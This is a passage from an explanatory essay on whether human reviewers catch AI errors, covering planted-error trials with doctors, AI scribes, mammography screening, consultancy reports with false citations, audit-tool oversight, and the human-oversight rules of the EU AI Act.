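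## Medicine: experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Court records contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Medical researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in AI output and counting how many doctors miss. Most of these experiments use fictional patients, so a missed error harms nobody, but the doctors also have less reason to be careful than they would at work.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

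*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Half the doctors received sound recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

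The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, although the faulty advice was wrong in only three. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those three cases and only the doctors who consulted ChatGPT, they lowered those doctors' scores on those cases by about 40 points.

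The trial had no group that worked without the AI, so this gap can't all be attributed to harm from trusting it. A doctor who rejected a wrong recommendation and reasoned for herself could still score lower than a colleague who had read a correct one.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests, and a traffic light for each case showing three other AI models' confidence in the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect plausibly lies between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

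The traffic light lets a doctor focus on the doubtful cases instead of working harder on all of them. However, it may work better on planted errors than on real ones. Other models can easily give a different answer from a mistake a researcher inserted, but they may make the same mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then stay green.

Doctors may also fail to notice that a tool has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 doctors classified heart sounds with an AI while researchers cut its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked.

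In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so a doctor could be right only by rejecting its answer. The doctors must therefore have rejected it in more than half of the cases, yet most did not report a problem. A hospital that relied on staff complaints to find a faulty tool could miss the fault for a long time, even if staff were correcting many of its mistakes.

Some of the doctors had to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. It did not help. In the last stage, these doctors were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment tested one narrow skill, 38% of the doctors were still in training, and few real systems fail so completely.

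### Errors in drafts

Doctors also use AI to write text that they then sign or send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug.

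At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited it and still left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes without AI, since the simulation had no comparison group that wrote its own replies. But the child's case, where only five of the 20 noticed the problem, suggests one way a draft can do harm. A doctor writing from scratch has to ask what is wrong with the child, while one given a fluent message about stomach bugs may only ask whether it reads well.

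*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial with real patients at a children's emergency department that compared 58 AI-drafted documents with 59 that staff had assembled from templates. Doctors edited 48 of the AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the patient's record, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the AI had expanded wrongly.

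A hospital that counted edits would have concluded that its doctors were checking the drafts carefully. A doctor who has just seen the patient can easily spot an unsupported statement, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like ordinary medical language. The trial's assessors judged that none of the errors left in the final records was serious, so the doctors may have concentrated on the mistakes that mattered most.

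Doctors who use such tools in practice seem more sceptical than those in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots rarely used AI-drafted messages and nearly always edited the ones they did use. But, as in the emergency department, they may have changed the tone or length of a message without checking its medical advice.

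*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial, which checked for signs that doctors were copying an AI's assessments. Some doctors had a chatbot's help and others did not. A computer program did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have responded to bad advice.

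### Radiology and the value of experience

The clearest results on how experience affects whether clinicians catch AI errors come from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

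| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. The most experienced were more than twice as likely as the beginners to reach the right answer despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. An employer who looked only at cases where the AI was correct would see little reason to pay extra for experience.

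Wrong advice did much less damage in a later experiment. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points. If these effects stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, its advice would improve the group's overall accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about three-quarters of cases.

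The participants had formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them from its errors. The heart-sound experiment suggests that this protection is unreliable, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

### How pay, quotas and inboxes reward speed

Many doctors in the United States earn more when they see more patients. A hypothetical doctor earns $80 for each 20-minute visit and signs 18 AI-drafted notes a day. Spending two extra minutes checking each note would take her 36 minutes a day, in which she could see almost two more patients and earn about $140. A salaried doctor would lose no pay by checking, but she might have to stay late.

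A reading quota has a similar effect on radiologists. A quota of 100 scans in an eight-hour shift leaves 4.8 minutes for each, so a radiologist who spends 15 minutes on a doubtful one has to spend less time on other scans or work late. The work is also monotonous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in screening programmes who read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, while the programmes struggle to find enough staff.

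Answering patients' messages often brings in no extra money. Primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages and continue after the clinic closes, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That averages 36 seconds per message. The number of messages rose by 157% during the pandemic and stayed high. The doctors in the simulation had only 18 drafts to review, so they may well have been more careful than they would be at the end of a real day.

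AI drafts relieve this pressure only slightly. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in a New York University study, but that reviewing and editing them could offset the gain. C4TBH, a research centre at Dartmouth, summarises a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients, which found that drafts may sometimes add editing work. If a clinic overestimates the time drafts save, its doctors may have to skip the editing to keep up.

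The law can also discourage a doctor from acting on what she finds. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who checks a recommendation and suspects it is wrong has to weigh the patient's interest against the risk that a court will ask why she overruled the AI. If she follows the recommendation anyway, her check has not changed the patient's care. Lawyers face a different incentive, since no court would punish a lawyer for removing an invented case.

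ProPublica reported in 2023 that the health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims that did not match its rules, and that its doctors then rejected them in batches. The doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors cannot have checked each case. Cigna described the system as simple sorting software that sped up payments and did not use AI.

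No published trial appears to have varied clinicians' pay, workload or deadlines to see whether this changes how many AI errors they catch. The registration of the 2025 trial in Pakistan, on the trial website MedPath, lists time limits, financial incentives and tiredness as things that could worsen automation bias, but every doctor in the trial had the same 75 minutes. That averaged 12.5 minutes per case, much longer than the 36 seconds for an inbox message.

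*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on, so tired doctors don't necessarily rely more on AI. A doctor in a hurry may ignore a tool that takes extra clicks, but when a tool produces a finished draft, accepting it is the fastest option.

### Where the time saved on notes goes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Scribes make some mistakes that no person would. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe used at a Dutch-speaking heart clinic. The scribe changed the stomach medicine pantoprazole to "plantenzorg" (plant care), and it added advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient mentioned cancer treatment elsewhere.

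A doctor is likely to notice if an AI scribe adds plant care to a heart patient's note, but may not notice if it leaves out an allergy. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, found that omissions may be particularly hard to catch. It also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures may not apply to current scribes, since *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying results from older speech recognition to systems that also interpret speech.

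The same review describes the largest comparison of time savings, a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters saved 16 minutes on writing notes and 13.4 minutes in the electronic record as a whole, compared with non-adopters. According to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, they also took on 0.49 more visits a week.

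A clinician with 32 scheduled hours a week and half-hour visits would save about 54 minutes a week and spend about 15 of them on extra patients. The other 39 minutes could go to checking, other work or finishing earlier, and the study does not show which. Editing a draft presumably counts as writing notes, so any checking done while editing has already been subtracted from the saving. Adopters spent slightly more time on other parts of the record, perhaps on test results or messages, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

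These clinicians had chosen to use a scribe. *Beyond Time Saved* points out that most estimates of time saved come from low-quality studies. Clinics that pay by the visit may also use more of the saved time for extra appointments than academic hospitals do.

Doctors in one emergency department spent an average of 173 seconds per patient on documentation during their shifts with an AI scribe and 254 seconds without one, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. After adjustment for differences between patients, the saving was 73 seconds per patient, or about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes (270 seconds) just to edit a draft. The emergency notes may have been shorter, and some doctors may have finished them after work, but the gap is a reason to doubt that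 busy doctors edit as thoroughly as volunteers do in a test.

Scribes might still improve checking indirectly, because a less exhausted doctor may read more carefully. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a randomised trial in which two scribes improved doctors' well-being and one also made their work less demanding. The trial did not test whether these doctors read more carefully.

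### Losing the ability to check

A doctor who has used AI for years may miss its errors because she has lost the skill to find them. In Huang and colleagues' terms, her verification reliability has fallen, whereas a doctor who chooses not to check has reduced her effort. A bonus for each error found could persuade the doctor who stopped checking to start again, but the one who lost the skill would need practice without the tool.

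The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. It looked at experienced endoscopists who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctors used it in some colonoscopies but not others. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

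This matters for checking because a doctor who can no longer find a polyp unaided will not notice when the AI leaves one unmarked. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could have caused some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

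| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The doctors also took longer over each examination with the AI, so they were not using it to hurry, although the time figures exclude many patients.

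Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. Doctors who look around the screen less because they expect the AI to alert them might start looking more again once it is gone. If so, the risk would be greatest for a doctor who works with AI most days and occasionally has to do without it.

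The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss of skill. Its estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were all gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six people.

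### Breast screening with less human reading

The strongest evidence that people can safely do less checking comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each lower-risk mammogram, and two read each higher-risk one. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If the figure counts readings, about 88% of the mammograms had one human reader and 12% had two.

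*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a study of more than 105,000 women after two years of follow-up. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screening has found nothing.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
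|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. They ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so it narrowly passed. The increase in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance.

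Radiologists in the AI group did less checking under rules set by the trial's protocol, which removed the second reading where the AI estimated that the risk was low and kept it where the risk was high. The researchers then waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. In an ordinary clinic, a radiologist who decided on her own to only glance at images that looked normal might save as much time, but nobody would compare her results with those of colleagues who read every image carefully.

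These results are compatible with the large errors that Dratsch and colleagues found. MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI did together in ordinary screening, where most images are normal. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the AI was wrong, and they made it wrong in 30% of the later cases. A radiologist who is poor at resisting bad suggestions may still find more cancers overall if the suggestions are usually good. MASAI therefore supports a well-tested division of labour, but it does not show that the remaining human reader would catch the AI's mistakes.

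The results also depend on what hospitals do with the time they save. AJMC, a US health-care journal, quotes Gommers as saying that AI could let radiologists focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. A hospital could instead raise the number of images each radiologist reads, and the trial did not test whether one tired reader would do as well. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. England began a larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

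### From error rates to careers

In most of the planted-error experiments, doctors took part only once, and the researchers did not ask which of them later became department heads. The one doctor who corrected all four faulty messages may have been the most careful of the 20 or just lucky that day. Even if she was the most careful, checking that carefully could have earned her patients' trust or made her fall behind on her inbox.

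The Norwegian colonoscopy figures are more useful on the first condition for selection, that people differ in lasting ways. One of the six experienced endoscopists had the highest detection rate in all three phases (37%, 35% and 38%), and another had the lowest in all three (12%, 13% and 9%). The trial ran for more than three years, so good and bad days are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the two doctors may have had very different patients, and finding polyps is not quite the same as checking an AI's output.

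Norway's national registry records each endoscopist's results under an anonymous number. If its managers could link those numbers to employment records, researchers could see whether doctors who find more polyps are more likely to gain senior posts, or whether hospitals favour those who examine more patients. Such a study would need to account for differences between patients and for promotions that depend on research or seniority.

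The closest evidence to a career history is one doctor's account, published by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum in 2024. They reported that Cigna had threatened to fire the doctor, who reviewed requests for treatment, because it considered her too slow. She said she had been double-checking the work of the nurses who prepared the cases, and that her managers cared more about speed than accuracy. Cigna disputed her account. She was checking work by people, not AI, but she describes the kind of pressure that would make a careful checker leave.

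## Finance, audit and consulting: errors that clients and regulators find

The doctor at Cigna was the second person to work on each case. Accounting and consulting firms usually have more people work on a draft before the client sees it. A junior prepares the work, a manager reviews it and a partner approves it. A separate team within the firm sets rules and inspects some finished jobs. In auditing, where a firm examines a company's accounts on behalf of its investors, an outside regulator inspects a few more.

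### How each layer can rely on the others

When AI writes the draft, the junior becomes its first checker. Suppose the drafts contain 1,000 errors, and the junior, the manager and the partner each catch 60% of the errors that reach them. Clients then receive 64 errors. If the manager and the partner instead catch only 10% each, because they assume the junior opened every source, clients receive 324, even though the same three people signed the file.

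The junior also has a reason to rely on the manager and the partner. If both are careful, they will catch 84% of the errors the junior misses, so most of the junior's checking makes no difference to what the client receives.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested how managers use an extra layer of review. They gave 813 finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to check up to five documents, such as draft budgets, that contained planted errors. Managers who believed an AI tool had written the drafts scored 0.48 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct.

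When a second review was free, 98% of the comparison group asked for one. In another version, managers who asked gained money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. Only 45% asked in that version. Asking makes sense for someone who has run out of time, but if nearly everyone asks, the next reviewer cannot tell which documents are doubtful.

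Other managers read that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written the same drafts. On average, this made no clear difference. But among managers whose companies list AI agents on their organisational charts, the score fell from 0.44 to about 0.37. The share of these managers who asked for a second review when it could cost them money rose from 50% to about 72%, and they held themselves less responsible for the documents. This result comes from a small part of the sample, as 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at such companies. Several of the researchers work for BCG, a consulting firm.

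### Accountants who use AI

The best field evidence on accountants is more encouraging. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. They found these differences between accountants who used AI and those who did not:

| Measure | Difference with AI |
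|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | +55% |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | −8.5 percentage points |
| Time to finish the monthly accounts | −7.5 days |
| Number of separate accounts in the ledger | +12% |

The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) calculates that the reduction was about 35%, since finishing a month's accounts normally took about 21.6 days. The figure for clients may reflect AI users working for the same clients more often, because CFO Brew (2025) notes that the two groups did not differ significantly in how many different clients they had overall.

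None of the four measures shows whether the accounts were right. A ledger that divides travel costs into flights, hotels and meals is more detailed than one that doesn't, even if half the hotel bills are wrongly listed under meals. Accountants could also finish sooner by reviewing less, but those who used AI spent more of their time on quality assurance, so they seem to have put some of the saved time into checking. In a small pilot experiment, participants randomly assigned to receive AI help sorted transactions faster and more accurately than those without it.

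Apart from the pilot, these findings compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not. More capable accountants may have adopted it first. Most of the surveyed accountants were customers of the AI accounting software company that worked with the researchers.

The software gives each suggestion a confidence score. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway. Experienced accountants also used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which are costs and income that belong to a month when no money changed hands. But the researchers were concerned that accountants in general tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions.

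Experienced accountants may have learned when to distrust a suggestion, or careless accountants may have left the profession before they became experienced. Choi and Xie ran their surveys in November 2024 and March 2025, too close together to observe either process.

Financial analysts should be easier to study, because each forecast can eventually be compared with the company's results. *Exploring Generative AI in Accounting* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses six early studies of how AI affects the production and use of financial information. But no study appears to have compared analysts' forecast errors with how carefully they checked AI output. Researchers would need many forecasts from each analyst, because a single error could have causes unrelated to checking. If an analyst predicts a profit of $2.00 a share and the company earns $1.80, the AI may have misread the sales figures,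 or a strike that nobody could have predicted may have reduced the profit.

### The Deloitte report in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte is one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, along with EY, KPMG and PwC. The contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000.

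The last round of review was short. In emails that DEWR released, officials proposed to send their comments by the end of 2 July 2025 and gave Deloitte the next day to review the changes. The final report is dated 4 July. Earlier drafts may have received longer reviews.

DEWR put the report online on 14 August, according to a statement in Region, a Canberra news site. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, then noticed a reference to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), he concluded that AI had probably invented the book, and he alerted the media.

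On 22 August, a journalist sent DEWR a list of errors, which the department later released with other letters and emails. Deloitte's report cited two nonexistent books on six pages and attributed them to Crawford. An article it attributed to another academic did not seem to exist either, and it gave a real article the wrong title. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

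DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. In early September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had also used AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR objected that Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause, and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.

Deloitte repaid 22% of the contract's value. Finance officials told a Senate hearing they had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

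Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report, and the firm delivered a corrected version on 26 September but stood by the report's findings. In a letter of apology, Deloitte's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not say which processes (Deloitte, 2025). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department replaced the corrected version in February 2026 to make further corrections, though these may have been minor.

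Deloitte's staff, their reviewers and the officials who commented on the draft could all have searched a library catalogue and found that the cited books did not exist. The person who discovered this had no part in the contract and happened to know the supposed author's field.

### Later cases

Since then, people have found false sources in reports from the other three Big Four firms and in another from Deloitte:

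| Report | Time from publication to discovery | Who found the errors | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | About a week | An academic | Partial refund |
| Deloitte, Canada | About six months | A news outlet | Corrections |
| EY, Canada | At least four months | GPTZero | Withdrawn |
| KPMG | About eight months | GPTZero and organisations named in the report | Withdrawn |
| PwC, Middle East | Unclear | GPTZero | Corrections promised |

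Deloitte's Canadian report cost the province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly $1.6 million. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the firm used invented papers in its analysis of whether health measures were worth their cost. Deloitte said it had used AI only for a small number of citations and that the corrections did not affect its findings. By late November 2025, nobody had announced a refund.

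Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* reports that two partners and a senior manager at EY had put their names to a paper in which 16 of the 27 citations were false. In the summary, they valued all loyalty points at just over $200 billion and said 30–50% were unused, but a few pages later they valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion, as AB magazine points out. A reviewer could have caught that mistake just by reading the whole paper.

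KPMG withdrew its AI report in June 2026 after several organisations, including the bank UBS, said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). KPMG, which rates its staff on AI objectives, already had a rule against such errors. A spokesperson said the firm expects its people to "validate content and verify independent sources", according to MEXC, a site that republishes news.

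*PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times verified the errors in four PwC reports. One web address in PwC's footnotes still contained a tag showing that the link had come from ChatGPT. PwC said it had quality controls but did not explain how the errors got past them, according to Brandsit's *False sources in PwC reports*. In November 2026, Accenture faced a similar accusation over as many as 15 invented citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

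These cases are weak evidence about how often consultants check their work. GPTZero sells software that detects AI writing, so it gains from the publicity, and it chose which reports to examine. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the PwC reports were marketing papers that helped partners win contracts. Firms may take more care over work that a client has paid for. The two Deloitte reports show that paid work can have the same problem, but not how common it is.

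### What audit firms measure

None of these reports was an audit. The UK audit regulator's *Thematic Review* (Financial Reporting Council (FRC), 2025) examined how the six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools. It found that all six tested tools before audit teams used them, but none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared these counts with usage targets. Like the leaderboards at Meta and Amazon, such counts do not show whether anyone questioned a tool's results.

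The FRC also described cases where one group relies on another's checks. Some UK firms did no extra testing on tools that their global network had approved, although they had usually contributed to the network's tests. Audit teams could rely on their firm's central approval and did not have to keep evidence of it in their own files. The firms expected those teams to ensure that the data they put into a tool was complete and accurate, but some approval documents did not mention this duty. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations on the approval form, while others put them in training material.

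This division of work is efficient if everyone knows who checks what. Hundreds of audit teams should not each have to test the same software, but a central test cannot show whether a team in Leeds gave the tool the right sales records or questioned an odd result.

The FRC collected its evidence in 2024, when the firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, so most of its findings concern data analysis software. It encouraged firms to start measuring the effect on quality, and FRC (2025) announced its first guidance on AI in audits the same week. The FRC does not appear to have reported since whether firms now measure this.

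Some firms try new tools on lower-risk audits first, so simply comparing audits done with and without a tool would make the tools look better than they are. A fairer test would be to assign the tools to audits at random and have inspectors grade the finished work without knowing which audits used them.

### Why public cases are an undercount

The Australian case is well documented because the client was a government department. The department published the report, and the government answered senators' questions and released correspondence under freedom of information law. A private company that found false references could ask for a discount without making the errors public. Even in the Australian case, a Deloitte spokesperson said only that the firm had resolved the matter "directly with the client".

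Suppose 1,000 consulting reports contain a false source, clients publish 50 of them, and outsiders check the sources in a fifth of those. The public then learns about ten, or 1%. Some clients will find errors in the other 990, but others will act on bad advice without ever knowing it.

A firm may therefore expect to lose little by skipping the check. If the Australian report had 150 references and each took six minutes of a junior's time to check, at A$300 an hour, the whole check would cost A$4,500. That would be worth paying if the chance of having to refund A$97,587 were above about 4.6%. A chance that high is plausible for a report the client will publish, but less so for one that will stay in the client's files. Damage to the firm's reputation would make checking more worthwhile, but only if people heard about the errors.

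Late discovery also weakens the effect of errors on careers. Suppose a firm assesses its staff once a year, their errors occur evenly through the year, and each error takes eight months to surface, as in the KPMG case. Two-thirds of that year's errors are still unknown at the assessment. A manager like Burke could be promoted for the number of reports he had delivered and move to another team before a client complained.

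It is also unclear whether firms punish the people responsible when errors surface. Deloitte's chief executive wrote that "appropriate actions are underway" under internal policies, but the firm does not appear to have published what those actions were. The refund cost the firm money, but it does not show whether anyone lost a bonus, a promotion or a job.

### Trading and lending

A bank that trades with its own money bears the losses, and often sees them quickly. Suppose an AI summary understates a company's debts, and a trader buys $10 million of the company's shares without checking the summary. If the price falls by 5% when other investors notice the debts, the bank loses $500,000. Its records show who placed the order, so the bank can trace the error within days.

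Luck can still hide carelessness, as it can in a promotion contest. If a takeover bid raised the share price, the trader would earn a bonus on a purchase based on a false figure, unless the bank also checked the figures behind profitable trades.

Losses on loans take longer to appear than trading losses. A borrower whose income the AI misread may make payments for two years before defaulting, and by then the loan officer may have been promoted for the number of loans they approved. If the bank has sold the loan, the buyer bears the loss unless the contract lets the buyer return the loan. Lending can therefore resemble consulting more than trading, even though loan officers and traders both handle their employer's money.

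These differences suggest that competition should favour careful checkers most where losses fall on the firm soon after the mistake. No study appears to have tested this by comparing how traders, lenders and consultants check AI output.

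## What follows for human oversight as a safeguard

A bank finds out when a borrower it accepted stops paying, but it may never find out that its AI turned away someone who would have repaid. The bank then loses some interest, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. Because most of the harm falls on the applicant, the bank has little reason of its own to look for such errors. European law will therefore require the bank to assign a person to oversee the system.

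Other safeguards also rely on a reviewer. A court can make lawyers certify that they have reviewed a filing, a hospital can make doctors sign AI-drafted notes, and an AI company can make an engineer approve code that its model wrote. If reviewers have a career reason to skim, they can comply with these rules and still catch few errors.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess borrowers or rank job applicants. It would not normally cover a tool that drafts Adams's briefs or a coding agent.

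The article applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
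- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article places a duty on the reviewers themselves.

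Nobody has to comply with these rules yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The dates below come from Cobalt, a law firm, and the examples from the National Law Review:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Employment, education, credit assessment, policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

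The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. High-risk systems must still have trained overseers.

### Time, authority and reward

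The Act gives reviewers the authority to disagree with the AI, but neither article says how much time they should have or covers their pay, targets or promotion. A regulator could argue that someone with 200 cases a day lacks the "necessary support", or that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace. However, Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

Suppose a loan officer has to decide 60 applications in an eight-hour day. She needs five minutes to accept the AI's recommendation and 35 to override it, because an override requires a written justification. If she accepts every recommendation, she finishes in five hours. Each override adds half an hour, so although she has the authority to override all 60, she can make only six before she has to work late.

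The clause on automation bias does little about this. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe it as requiring providers to enable awareness of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen but does not control the loan officer's workload. Awareness may not be enough even when people have time. In the Pakistani trial, doctors trained to evaluate AI output scored much lower when given faulty advice than colleagues given sound advice.

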